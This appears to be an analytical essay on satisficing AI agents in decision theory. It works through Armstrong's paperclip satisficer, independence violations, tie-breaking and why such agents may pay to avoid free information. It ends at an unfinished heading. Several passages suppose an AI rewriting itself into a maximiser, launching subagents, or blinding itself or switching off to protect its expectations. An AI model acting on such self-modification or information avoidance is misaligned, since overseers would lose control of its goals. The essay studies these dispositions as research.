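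Satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one, which appeals to people who worry about an AI that pursues a goal without limit. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) uses the example of an AI that makes paperclips. If it maximises the expected number of paperclips, it always has a reason to use more of the universe to make more. If its utility stops rising at nine paperclips, it has no use for a tenth, but it can never be completely sure that it has nine, so it may count them obsessively. Armstrong's satisficer aims for an expected total of nine, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then has no reason to make more or to check the ones it has.

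Armstrong nevertheless thought that such an agent could be as dangerous as a maximiser. A maximiser can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer in the same position. An agent that can rewrite itself could therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser, which may be easier than following a complicated strategy as a satisficer. A commenter asked why the agent would rewrite itself if it already expected to reach its target. In that case it is indifferent, because both options are acceptable. The argument is stronger when remaining a satisficer would leave the agent short of its target, as in a game show that another commenter devised.

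Later writers have also used the idea of a satisficer. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm for agents that aim for a range of expected results instead of the highest. If the only goal is an expected total of at least some number, the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer, but it can avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer would. *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals* (2026), a question on the forum LessWrong, calls current AI models satisficers because they don't seem to reason about removing every doubt that they have finished a task. This use of the word is looser because it describes how the models behave and doesn't involve an explicit threshold.

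### Capping the average or capping each outcome

An agent that maximises E[min(X, t)] looks similar, but it caps each outcome before taking the average. One commenter on Armstrong's post compared the two formulas using a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips. With t = 9, the threshold satisficer is content with the gamble because the expected number of paperclips is 10. The capped-utility agent counts the prize as nine paperclips, so it values the gamble at practically nothing. The table gives both agents' values for this and other options, with t = 9.

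| Option | Expected number | Threshold satisficer: min(E[X], 9) | Capped-utility agent: E[min(X, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 for certain | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 90% chance of a million | 900,000 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 | 10 | 9 | 9/10^100 |

The capped-utility agent never values a lottery more highly than the satisficer does. Since min(X, t) is never greater than X or t, its average can't be greater than E[X] or t. The two agents assign a lottery the same value if no outcome is above the threshold or if none is below it. When a lottery has outcomes on both sides of the threshold, only the satisficer lets a surplus in one outcome make up for a shortfall in another.

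The capped-utility agent maximises expected utility, with u(x) = min(x, t). It therefore satisfies independence, and by Good's theorem it never refuses free information.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* also drew the objection that an agent that cares about expected utility is hardly a satisficer, because people expect a satisficer to mostly ignore small chances of huge gains and prefer a better chance of just enough. This is a fair complaint about the name, but the capped-utility agent has the fault that Armstrong's satisficer avoids. When it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, it values its position at 8.1, and it can still gain up to 0.9 by checking the paperclips and replacing any that are missing, or by making spares.

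The two agents are easy to confuse. Another commenter proposed giving the satisficer a utility equal to the expected number of paperclips, capped at 9, or min(E[X], 9). Armstrong replied that this was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. But the proposed formula assigns a number to a whole lottery, whereas a utility function in the usual sense assigns one to each outcome. No utility function over outcomes can produce the satisficer's ranking, because the ranking violates independence.

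### How mixing breaks and creates ties

Let t = 9, and compare 9 for certain with 10 for certain. Both are acceptable, so the agent is indifferent. Now mix each of them half and half with 8 for certain. The expected values are

1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 8 = 8.5 and 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 8 = 9.

Only the mixture with 10 is acceptable, so the agent strictly prefers it. Mixing has broken a tie, which the independence axiom forbids.

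Mixing can also create a tie. The agent prefers 8 for certain to 7 for certain, because neither reaches the threshold and 8 is closer. If we mix each half and half with 100 for certain, the expected values are 54 and 53.5. Both mixtures are acceptable, so the agent no longer has a preference.

Both violations arise because the agent applies its threshold to the average over all the branches. Suppose it gets lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise, and let a and c be their expected values. The mixture is acceptable if pa + (1 − p)c ≥ t. Solving for a gives

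a ≥ t + (t − c) × (1 − p)/p.

If C is worth less than the threshold t, A must exceed t by enough to make up the difference. With c = 8 and p = 1/2, A must be worth at least 9 + 1 = 10, so 9 is no longer enough. If C is worth more than t, A can be worth less than t. With c = 100, an A worth 9 − 91 = −82 is enough. If C is worth exactly t, mixing doesn't change the requirement and the agent doesn't violate the axiom.

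Unlike the agent at the wheel, the satisficer satisfies betweenness, the condition in Gul and Lantto's theorem. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, either both reach the threshold or both have the same expected value below it. Any mixture of the two then also reaches the threshold or has that same expected value, so the agent is indifferent between the mixture and either lottery. A tie can break only when two acceptable lotteries are each mixed with an unacceptable one.

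### Why the ranking never reverses

Wakker's argument requires an agent that prefers B to A but prefers a mixture containing A to the same mixture with B in place of A. A threshold satisficer never has such preferences. To prove this, suppose it strictly prefers B to A, so V(B) > V(A).

1. Raising a lottery's expected value never lowers min(E[X], t). So V(B) can be greater than V(A) only if E[B] > E[A].
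2. The expected value of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected values of its parts. So for any C and any p above 0, pE[B] + (1 − p)E[C] > pE[A] + (1 − p)E[C].
3. Capping both sides at t can make them equal but can't reverse their order. So V(pB + (1 − p)C) ≥ V(pA + (1 − p)C).

The agent therefore never strictly prefers the mixture with A. The cap can make the agent indifferent between options with different expected values, but it never makes the agent prefer the option with the lower expected value.

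For the same reason, the satisficer can't have strict Allais preferences, but it can make the Allais choices. In the version with a hundred tickets, the first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble with an expected value of $2,409. A satisficer with a threshold of $2,000 accepts either, and it takes the certain $2,400 if its tie-breaking rule favours certainty. In the second choice, the options have expected values of 0.34 × 2,400 = $816 and 0.33 × 2,500 = $825. Neither reaches the threshold, so it takes the gamble with the higher expected value. Someone who sees only these two choices might wrongly conclude that the agent strictly prefers certainty in the first.

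The satisficer meets Wakker's other three axioms, at least for lotteries with finite expected values. It can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive, because V assigns each lottery a number. It satisfies continuity because a small enough chance of C changes a lottery's expected value, and so V, arbitrarily little. Since the satisficer meets these axioms and all its violations of independence involve an indifference, the case Wakker set aside, it is a counterexample to his remark that any violation can take the strict form.

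Gustafsson (2020) uses a similar agent to show that a version of independence that forbids only strict reversals is too weak to yield expected utility theory, even together with the other axioms. Every outcome is good, neutral or "cancelling". The agent values a lottery at the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or at zero if the difference is negative. If we count good outcomes as 1, neutral ones as 0 and cancelling ones as −1, this value is max(E[X], 0), which has a floor where the satisficer has a cap. The agent prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but if we mix each half and half with a cancelling outcome, it values both mixtures at 0. Gustafsson calls this theory implausible and uses it only as an illustration. The satisficer has the same structure but also a practical motivation.

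Gustafsson also shows when an indifference does lead to a strict reversal. The main extra condition is that a lottery always gets worse if one of its possible prizes gets worse. The satisficer prefers 8 to 7 but is indifferent once we mix each with 100. If lowering the 8 to 7.5 made the mixture worse, the satisficer would prefer the mixture of 7 and 100 to the mixture of 7.5 and 100, even though it prefers 7.5 to 7. That would be a strict reversal. But the satisficer is indifferent to the reduction, because the mixture is still worth 53.75, far above its threshold of 9. Wakker's remark therefore looks sound for agents that always prefer better prizes, such as the agent at the wheel, but not for satisficers.

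### What the tie-breaking rule decides

The satisficer never strictly reverses a preference, so Wakker's proof doesn't show that it would refuse free information. We have to check what happens when mixing creates a tie and when it breaks one. In both cases, suppose that before choosing, the agent can learn whether the mixing event occurs.

When the agent chooses between 8 and 7 but gets 100 if the mixing event doesn't occur, it values both mixtures at 9, so mixing creates a tie. If the agent learns that the event has occurred, it takes 8, so learning gives it the mixture of 8 and 100. The information is therefore worth nothing, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

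Suppose the agent gets its choice of 9 or 10 if the event occurs, and 8 if it doesn't. Both 9 and 10 are acceptable to the agent, but mixing each with 8 breaks the tie. Without the information, the agent picks the mixture with 10, which it values at 9. If it learns that the event has occurred, its choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the rule selects 10, the agent ends up with the same mixture as before and the information does no harm. If the rule selects 9, the agent ends up with a mixture worth only 8.5, so the information has negative value.

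A rule that always selects the option with the highest expected value prevents this harm in every decision, not just in Wakker's tree. By Good's theorem, free information can't lower the expected value of the choices made by an agent with this rule, so it can't lower V either. But such an agent behaves exactly like a maximiser, which defeats the purpose of building a satisficer.

An expected-utility maximiser needs a tie-breaking rule too, but the rule can't make information harmful. If the agent is indifferent between two options, independence implies that it is also indifferent between their mixtures with any third lottery, so it doesn't matter which option it takes. Exact ties are also rare for a maximiser, as a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out, whereas a satisficer faces a tie whenever two options reach the threshold, however different they are otherwise.

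In 2015, Armstrong argued that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. People imagine an agent that does the minimum required to reach its goal, but don't specify what "minimum required" means. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5, and one minute from now it can press a button that makes a paperclip, which is enough to meet that target. It could spend the minute turning itself into a maximiser, or it could send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both plans meet the target as well as waiting quietly does. Designers who want the agent to wait have to build that in, so the agent's definition must include a tie-breaking rule as well as a threshold.

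Some descriptions of satisficing already include such a rule. A commenter on Armstrong's post described an agent that searches until it finds something good enough, so its choice depends on the order in which options come up. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* describes quantilization as a form of satisficing that gives some probability to every achievable expected total above a threshold. Under either rule, an agent that has learned of the mixing event could take 9 when 10 is available.

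Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, calculated how much the tie-breaking rule can matter for a related agent, which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. Chance draws two numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses one as its utility. Suppose the bounds lie just below and just above 1/2, and the agent takes a number between them if it can. Usually neither number is within the bounds, so the agent has to break a tie. If it chooses at random, it averages 1/2 and meets its goal. If it takes the larger number, it averages about 2/3, which is above the upper bound. Armstrong added that if such an agent can't modify itself, it might prefer not to receive information, "depending on how it breaks ties".

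## When a threshold satisficer would pay not to know

In a comment on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, BruceyB describes Sally, a threshold satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips. Sally is on a game show that starts with a fair coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns them down.

BruceyB used the story to show that a satisficer can have a reason to rewrite itself. After a win, Sally will accept the 9 because it meets her target. Before the toss, she expects 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and expect 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 10 = 9, so Sally can reach her target by turning herself into a maximiser before the toss. Armstrong liked the example and added a mention of it to his post.

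To make the story about information, suppose Sally now has to write on a card which prize she will take if she wins. She can hand in the card before the toss or watch the toss first. She pays nothing to watch, and watching doesn't change the prizes, so the information is free.

If she hands in the card early, writing "9" is worth 8.5 and writing "10" is worth 9. Only "10" meets her target, so she writes that. If she watches and wins, both prizes meet her target, and her choice depends on her tie-breaking rule.

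| When Sally fills in the card | Prize she takes if she wins | Expected number before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 10 | 9 |
| After the toss, taking the first acceptable prize | 9 | 8.5 |
| After the toss, choosing at random | 9 or 10 | 8.75 |
| After the toss, taking the larger prize | 10 | 9 |

BruceyB's Sally takes the first acceptable prize, so the information is worth 8.5 − 9 = −0.5 to her, or −0.25 if she breaks ties at random. Either way, she meets her target only by not watching. But to know this, she has to foresee what she will do after a win. A naive Sally would plan to watch and then write "10", and would change her mind when she won.

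Sally follows the same rule before and after the toss. She accepts any option with an expected value of at least 9. Another commenter objected that BruceyB had changed her rule halfway through, because she cares about her average before the toss but seems to treat 9 and 10 as equally good after it, like an agent with a capped utility function. The difference comes from her options, which are gambles that include a 50% chance of 8 before the toss and two sure prizes after a win. Sally violates independence because she doesn't rank the two options the same way in both situations.

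She also differs from Wakker's agent, which picks ticket B on green because it prefers ticket B. After a win, Sally prefers neither prize.

### When learning can hurt

The following calculation shows when free information can hurt a threshold satisficer, and by how much. Suppose the agent may receive one of several messages before it chooses, and message i has probability pᵢ. Three quantities matter:

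- m is the highest expected value available without a message.
- Mᵢ is the highest expected value available after message i.
- cᵢ is the expected value of the option the agent actually takes after message i.

If Mᵢ is below the threshold t, the agent takes the best option, so cᵢ = Mᵢ. If Mᵢ is at least t, cᵢ can be anywhere from t to Mᵢ, depending on the options and the tie-breaking rule. Choosing without a message is worth min(m, t) to the agent, and choosing after one is worth min(Σ pᵢcᵢ, t).

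Suppose first that no message can raise the best option above t. Then the agent takes an option worth Mᵢ every time, as a maximiser would. By Good's theorem, the average of the Mᵢ is at least m, so the information can't hurt.

If the best option is worth at least t after every message, the agent always takes something worth at least t, so its average can't fall below t. The information may also help it. If one of two closed boxes holds 12 paperclips and the other holds 4, picking blindly is worth 8. An agent with a target of 9 that learns which box is which takes the 12, so the information raises its position from 8 to 9.

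Harm therefore requires at least one message that leaves the best option below t and at least one that lifts it above t. It also requires a tie-breaking rule under which the agent gives up some of the surplus, since an agent that always took Mᵢ would again average at least m. Sally's game meets all three requirements. If she loses, she gets 8, and if she wins, she takes 9 although 10 is available.

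The largest possible loss follows in three steps:

1. Whatever the tie-breaking rule, cᵢ is at least min(Mᵢ, t).
2. The average of the cᵢ is therefore at least Σ pᵢ min(Mᵢ, t). This sum can't exceed t, so choosing after a message is worth at least this much to the agent.
3. Choosing without a message is worth min(m, t). So the loss is at most min(m, t) − Σ pᵢ min(Mᵢ, t).

For Sally, this is 9 − (1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 9) = 0.5, which is what she loses if she takes the first acceptable prize. An agent loses the full amount only if it takes an option worth exactly t after every message that raises the best option's value above t.

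The three requirements don't guarantee harm. Suppose the card offers three choices. The first pays 8 on a loss, the second 10 on a win, and the third 12 on a win. Each pays nothing otherwise. Choosing blindly is worth at most 6. If Sally watches, she gets 8 when she loses and at least 10 when she wins, so she meets her target even if she passes up the 12. The formula for the largest loss gives 6 − 8.5 = −2.5, which means she is sure to gain at least 2.5. She actually gains 3.

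The loss is also limited by how far the messages take the agent below or above its threshold. It can't exceed the average shortfall, Σ pᵢ max(t − Mᵢ, 0), because min(m, t) is at most t. It also can't exceed the average surplus, Σ pᵢ max(Mᵢ − t, 0), because min(m, t) is at most m, which is at most the average of the Mᵢ. Both averages are 0.5 in Sally's game. If she had a 99% chance of winning the toss, the average shortfall would be only 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If she had a 1% chance, the average surplus would be 0.01. With these prizes, watching is most harmful when the coin is fair.

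Whether she refuses to watch depends just as much on her target. Suppose she always takes the first acceptable prize. If her target is 8.5 or less, she still meets it when she watches. If it is above 9, the 9 is no longer acceptable after a win, so she waits for the 10 and loses nothing by watching. She therefore refuses to watch only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9, a narrow range like the one for the agent at the wheel.

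### What Sally would pay

Suppose the show charges f paperclips for handing in the card early and takes the fee from her winnings. (She can pay half a paperclip by staking a whole one on a coin toss, since she only cares about the expected number.) Handing in the card early is now worth 9 − f, and watching is worth 8.5. With any fee, neither option meets her target.

By definition, Sally takes the option with the highest expected value when none is acceptable, so she pays any fee below 0.5. She pays because of this fallback rule, not because of her target, which she misses whether or not she pays.

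*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a standard model in which the agent instead chooses at random when every action falls short of its aspiration level. If Sally followed this model, she would still refuse to watch if refusing were free, because only refusing would meet her target. But if there were a fee for refusing, she would pay it half the time, however large it was.

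If the later prize is 11 instead of 10, handing in the card early is worth 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 11 = 9.5. A fee of 0.5 reduces this to 9, exactly her target, while watching and taking the first acceptable prize is still worth 8.5. Paying is the only acceptable option, so she pays regardless of her fallback rule. If that rule is to maximise, she will pay anything up to 1, although a fee above 0.5 puts her below her target.

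In this version the value of the information is still −0.5, because she values the early card at min(9.5, 9) = 9. The most she would pay to avoid watching is 1, twice what she loses by watching. In general, if watching would leave the agent below t, the highest fee it would pay is m − Σ pᵢcᵢ, while its loss from watching is min(m, t) − Σ pᵢcᵢ. When m exceeds t, the difference is the surplus m − t. The agent doesn't value that surplus, so it will pay all of it to avoid dropping below its threshold.

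The fee Sally will pay can be much larger than the shortfall it avoids, so its size is a poor measure of how much harm the information would do. Suppose the prizes are again 9 and 10, but Sally has a 99% chance of winning the toss. Handing in the card early is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 8 = 9.98, and watching is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 8 = 8.99. Watching would leave her 0.01 short of her target of 9, and she will pay up to 0.98 to avoid it, since that still leaves her with exactly 9.

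Sally would pay just as much to have the host withdraw the prize of 9. If the only prize for winning is 10, she can watch the toss and still have an expected payoff of 9. Seeing the result hurts her only because a merely acceptable prize is on offer at the time.

### Why perfect information doesn't protect her

The agent at the wheel refused to learn where the wheel stopped but welcomed a report that removed all its uncertainty. For Sally, the coin toss has negative value even though it provides perfect information. Once the coin has landed, she knows exactly what each choice will give her.

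Schlee proved that, under his background assumptions, perfect information never hurts an agent that satisfies weak dominance. Sally meets those assumptions but violates weak dominance. The lottery (10, 8) pays 10 if she wins the toss and 8 if she loses, and (9, 8) pays 9 if she wins and 8 if she loses. She considers sure prizes of 9 and 10 equally good, so whichever way the coin lands, she considers the prize from (9, 8) at least as good as the prize from (10, 8). Weak dominance therefore requires her to value (9, 8) at least as highly as (10, 8), but she values (9, 8) at 8.5 and (10, 8) at 9.

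These are the two lotteries Schlee's proof needs. The proof assumes that an informed agent ends up with (9, 8) when the prizes tie. For Sally, the prizes tie in every state, so that step depends on her tie-breaking rule.

Sally's violation is milder than that of the earlier agent that disliked spread and turned down a gamble that yielded more in every state. She never prefers fewer paperclips to more, in any state or on average. She does violate the requirement that two prizes she finds equally good be interchangeable inside a gamble, because for her an extra paperclip after a win can make up for a shortfall after a loss.

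### Indifference to information

A satisficer can fail to seek information without having any reason to avoid it. If m is at least t, choosing now is worth t, and learning more can't raise that value. The information therefore has zero value if the agent's later choices would still average at least t, and negative value if they wouldn't.

Suppose a losing contestant gets 10 paperclips instead of 8. Every outcome now meets Sally's target, and so does every average of them, so she has no reason to watch the toss or to avoid watching it. A maximiser would also gain nothing from watching the toss, because it would take the 10 in any case. But if the choice were between a box with 30 paperclips and a box with 10, a maximiser would want to know which was which, and Sally wouldn't care.

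Learning models usually describe satisficing this way. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) discusses an agent that tries rarely chosen actions while no known action meets its satisfaction level. Once an action meets it, the agent keeps choosing that action. In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, the standard satisficer likewise stops searching when it finds an action above its aspiration level. Both agents stop because they have what they need, and nothing in these rules would make them refuse free information.

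The two attitudes are easy to confuse if you only observe the agent's behavior. An agent that expects 12 and needs 9 is indifferent to any fee up to 3, whether for learning something or for avoiding it. If it pays for ignorance, that may only reflect its tie-breaking rule. A better test is to charge just enough for refusing the information to put the agent slightly below its threshold. An agent for which the information has zero value will then accept it, because accepting still meets the threshold. The original Sally will still refuse, because 9 minus a small fee is more than 8.5.

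### The same problem in operations research

Researchers in industrial planning had come across a similar effect fourteen years before Wakker's paper. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) gave an example of a decision-maker with a chance constraint, a requirement that a plan must meet with at least a stated probability. This decision-maker puts a negative value on sample information and an even lower value on perfect information.

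The same pattern can occur when a shop owner decides how much to stock, as in this example with illustrative numbers that are not Blau's. Demand is 1 unit with probability 0.9 and 10 units with probability 0.1. Each unit of stock costs 1, and the owner wants the cheapest stock that has at least a 90% chance of meeting demand. With no forecast, 1 unit is enough, at a cost of 1. With a perfect forecast, the owner applies the 90% rule to the predicted demand, and so must stock 10 units when demand will be high. The average cost rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so the forecast has a value of −0.9.

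Now suppose the forecast detects high demand only half the time and never raises a false alarm. An alarm has probability 0.05 and requires 10 units. Without an alarm, the chance of high demand is 0.05/0.95 ≈ 5%, so 1 unit is enough. The average cost is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45, and the forecast is worth −0.45.

Like Sally, the owner applies a threshold to the average over all cases before the news and to a single case after it. But the news leads Sally to settle for too little, while it leads the owner to buy more reliability than the rule required before the news.

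The example started a long argument in *Management Science*. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* appeared soon afterwards. In 1985 R. Jagannathan replaced the constraint with a utility function, which eliminated the negative values of information. Irving LaValle replied in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* that Jagannathan's problem was not equivalent to Blau's, so Jagannathan hadn't refuted Blau. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau used a numerical example to show how hard it is to make sense of the value of information while keeping the constraint.

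LaValle's answer applies to satisficers too. If Sally capped each outcome at 9 before averaging, she would no longer mind watching, but only because she would value a 10 no more than a 9. She would value an early card with "10" on it at 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 9 = 8.5, the same as a card with "9".

### Changing how she breaks ties

How much watching the toss hurts Sally depends on her tie-breaking rule and the size of the later prize. The next table gives the value of watching when the first prize is 9 and the later prize is 10, 11 or 20.

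| What she does after a win | Later prize 10 | Later prize 11 | Later prize 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first acceptable prize | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chooses at random | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the larger prize | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A random choice between 9 and 11 averages 10, just enough to make up for the 8 after a loss. So random tie-breaking is harmless when the surplus is large enough, but taking the first acceptable prize never helps, however good the later one is.

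Taking the larger prize always works, but it makes Sally a maximiser, which would hold out for a million-paperclip prize if there were one. Someone who wants a satisficer will probably choose a rule that gives up surplus instead.

A preference for safe options is one such rule. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* cites foraging studies in which animals that expect more food than they need tend to prefer reliable sources. Suppose the later prize is an even chance of 5 or 15, which averages 10. A satisficer that breaks ties in favour of reliability takes the sure 9 and gives up 1 on average, so it also has a reason not to watch the toss.

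It matters why the agent gives up the surplus. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, distinguishes two ways of choosing less than the best. An agent may aim at the best but have a competing reason to take something else, or may reject the better option because the good-enough one already provides what they really want. Tucker calls only the second "satisficing".

If Sally takes the 9 because waiting is tedious, we should include the tedium in the outcomes. Suppose waiting is as bad for her as losing k paperclips. The later prize is then worth 10 − k, and handing in a card with "10" on it is worth 9 − k/2. Watching then makes her worse off by only 0.5 − k/2, and by nothing once k reaches 1. So her aversion to information is greatest when she has no reason to prefer the 9, and it disappears when that reason is worth as much to her as the paperclip she gives up.

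### Carrying the target forward

Sally could also keep her tie-breaking rule and change her target as events unfold. By the formula for mixtures in the previous section, if she gets a prize with probability p and 8 otherwise, the prize must be worth at least 9 + (9 − 8) × (1 − p)/p to meet her target of 9. With a fair coin, this is 10. So if Sally raises her target to 10 when she wins, she turns down the 9, and watching does her no harm. She can still ignore a prize of a million if there is one.

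*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) makes the same adjustment in a different problem. A system must spend no more than 12.5% of its time, on average, in bad states. With probability 1/2, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in them. Otherwise it reaches a choice, where the more profitable option leads to 10%. Someone who started from this choice would take that option, because 10% is within the limit. Someone who plans from the beginning can't, because the average would be (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%. The paper shows that the original plan remains optimal at the later choice if the limit there is lowered to 5%, which keeps the overall average within (20% + 5%)/2 = 12.5%.

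They admit that not everyone will like this solution. An event that can no longer happen still restricts what the agent may do, which consequentialism forbids. The adjustment also grows as the branch becomes less likely. If Sally had only a 1 in 10 chance of winning, she would have to hold out for 9 + 1 × 9 = 18 after a win, and half of this would be compensation for losses that didn't occur. In other cases the adjustment makes the later constraint unreasonably lax. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the decision-maker can control. Sally can't control the 8, so on this advice her target would apply only to what she does after a win. But then the 9 would be good enough even before the toss, and her average would no longer have to reach 9.

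The algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* updates the agent's target automatically. It first computes what a few reference policies would achieve from every state. When chance moves the agent to a new state, the algorithm sets the new target at the same relative position between the reference values as the old one. Suppose Sally can choose between 9, 10 and 50 after a win, and the reference policies are "take 9" and "take 50". Before the toss these are worth 8.5 and 29, so her target of 9 is 1/41 of the way from the lower to the higher. After a win they are worth 9 and 50, so her new target is 10. She can meet it by taking the 10, or by choosing the 50 with probability 1/41 and the 9 otherwise.

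An agent of this kind doesn't have to maximise, and news about the toss doesn't make it miss its target. But it needs to remember more than its current state. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) finds that when a problem includes a constraint on an expected value or on a probability, plans generally stay optimal over time only if decisions depend on the whole probability distribution over states. After a win, for example, Sally has to know that she had a 50% chance of getting 8.

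### Planning ahead and self-modification

Sally could instead fix a complete plan before the toss and carry it out, as a resolute agent does. The plan "watch, and take the 10 if I win" is worth 9, the same as handing in the card early, so she loses nothing by watching. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that an agent using updateless decision theory would do this. Such an agent chooses the best overall policy and doesn't revise it when it learns more.

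Armstrong concluded that an agent that plans this way would in many situations behave like a maximiser from the start. He added that it might still turn itself into a maximiser as a precaution if it couldn't be sure of working out every correct strategy in advance. A commenter replied that a planning satisficer stays closer to the original design, because it can apply its usual tie-breaking rule to all the plans that meet its target. This seems right. In BruceyB's game the two agents look alike only because 9 is both Sally's target and the most she can expect. If the prizes were 9, 10 and 50, a planner would rule out the 9 but could settle for the 10, which gives an average of 9, while a maximiser would take the 50.

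In Wakker's set-up, the agent has no way to fix its later choice. In a 2017 post about agents that keep their expected utility between two bounds, Armstrong argued that information never has negative value for such an agent if it can modify itself before the information arrives. His proof is that the agent can always turn itself into one that ignores the information, so it can do at least as well with the information as without it.

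The argument doesn't depend on the bounds, so it also covers Sally. She can safely watch if she first rewrites herself to take the 10 whatever she sees. She has to do this before the toss, because after a win she is content with the 9 and has no reason to change. The change must also be free. If it costs as much as 0.5, she does no better by rewriting herself than by watching as she is. Even when the change is free, watching is worth only as much to her as not watching, so she might still decline to watch.

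In BruceyB's example, Sally turns herself into a maximiser, but adding a single instruction to refuse the 9 would be enough. Both changes give her an expected 9, so her target gives her no reason to choose the smaller one, and a designer would have to add one. A designer who feared the larger change could prevent Sally from modifying herself at all. She would then remain a satisficer, but unless she could bind herself in some other way, she would again have a reason to pay not to see the toss.

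## Agents that must keep their expected value above the threshold

Sally's expected value only has to meet her target at the moment she makes a choice. If she hands in a card with "10" on it, loses the toss and gets 8 paperclips, she still hasn't broken her rule. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one participant thought a satisficer would rather have 20 paperclips for certain than a 90% chance of an astronomically large number, because only the sure 20 guarantees that it will stay satisfied. But Armstrong's satisficer is indifferent, since both options meet its target now. Someone else had tried to design an agent that stays satisfied and couldn't get it to work.

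Suppose an AI must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold after reaching it. According to a comment in the thread, the AI "will simply blind itself or turn itself off" once it reaches the threshold, because its expectation can't fall if it never learns anything new. Below, a strict satisficer means an agent with this requirement.

### Why any news is a risk

Suppose an agent has settled on a plan and currently expects m from it. It may receive one of several messages. Message i has probability pᵢ, and would change the expected value of the plan to eᵢ. Then

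p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … = m.

An agent's current expectation is the average of the expectations it might have after hearing a message, so if one message would raise it, another must lower it. An agent exactly at its threshold therefore risks falling below it whenever it hears something that might raise its expectation.

Armstrong's AI is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. Suppose that if it is wrong, it has made none. Its expected number of paperclips is then 9, which is exactly its target. If it counts them, there is a 90% chance that this expectation rises to 10 and a 10% chance that it drops to zero. A strict satisficer therefore won't count them.

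This assumes that the agent can't fix a bad result. If it could make another batch with the same 90% chance of success, its expected value after counting would be either 10 or 9, so it could count safely. An agent that has turned itself off can't fix anything, so turning itself off meets the requirement only if what it leaves behind is already worth at least t.

An ordinary threshold satisficer doesn't mind counting finished paperclips, because the count can't lead it to settle for too little, but a strict satisficer refuses even information that can't change any choice, regardless of its tie-breaking rule. A strict Sally would refuse to watch the toss even if the only prize for winning were 10, because if she lost she would know she was getting only 8.

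A strict satisficer can meet its requirement either by making sure that no possible outcome is worth less than t or by not learning which outcome it has. If it can't avoid learning the outcome, it has to take the sure 20 over the gamble, as the participant in the thread wanted. Otherwise, it may take the gamble and never look at the result. Avoiding the result will often be easier than removing the last 10% of risk, so the requirement makes the agent cautious only when it has no control over what it learns.

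### How much a margin helps

An agent whose expectation is above the threshold has some room for bad news. Suppose no outcome is worth more than B, and let q be the chance that a message takes the agent's expectation below t. After such a message, the agent expects less than t. After any other message, it expects at most B. The average of its later expectations is m, so

m ≤ q × t + (1 − q) × B, which gives q ≤ (B − m)/(B − t).

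If the AI is 99% sure of its ten paperclips, m is 9.9, and the chance of falling below 9 is at most 0.1/1 = 10%. The actual chance depends on the kind of report. A full count has only a 1% chance of bad news. An alarm that always sounds when the paperclips are missing, but also gives false alarms, can take the agent below its threshold more often:

| Report | Chance of bad news | Expected number after bad news | Safe for a strict satisficer? |
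|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | 1% | 0 | No |
| Alarm that sounds 9% of the time | 9% | 8.9 | No |
| Alarm that sounds 20% of the time | 20% | 9.5 | Yes |

When the second alarm sounds, the chance that the paperclips are missing is only 1/20, so the agent's expected value is still 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The strict satisficer can listen to this alarm because it is too unreliable to push the expected value below the threshold.

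The same limit applies to any series of messages. We can record the agent's expectation when it first falls below t, or after the last message if it never does. The recorded value still averages m, so the inequality holds with q as the chance that the expectation ever falls below t. A designer who could accept a 5% chance of that happening could let the agent receive every message once its expectation reached 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.95.

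Under the strict requirement, a message is safe only if every possible version of it leaves the agent's expectation at t or above. If the agent's expectation is exactly t, the only safe messages are those that don't change it, such as a report on the colour of the paperclips. Complete information is safe only if the agent has already ruled out every outcome below t.

If outcomes have no upper limit, even a large margin above the threshold may give almost no protection. An agent with a one in a million chance of 20 million paperclips, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 20, which is more than twice its threshold. If it learns the result, its expected value will almost certainly drop to zero.

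### Agents with an upper limit too

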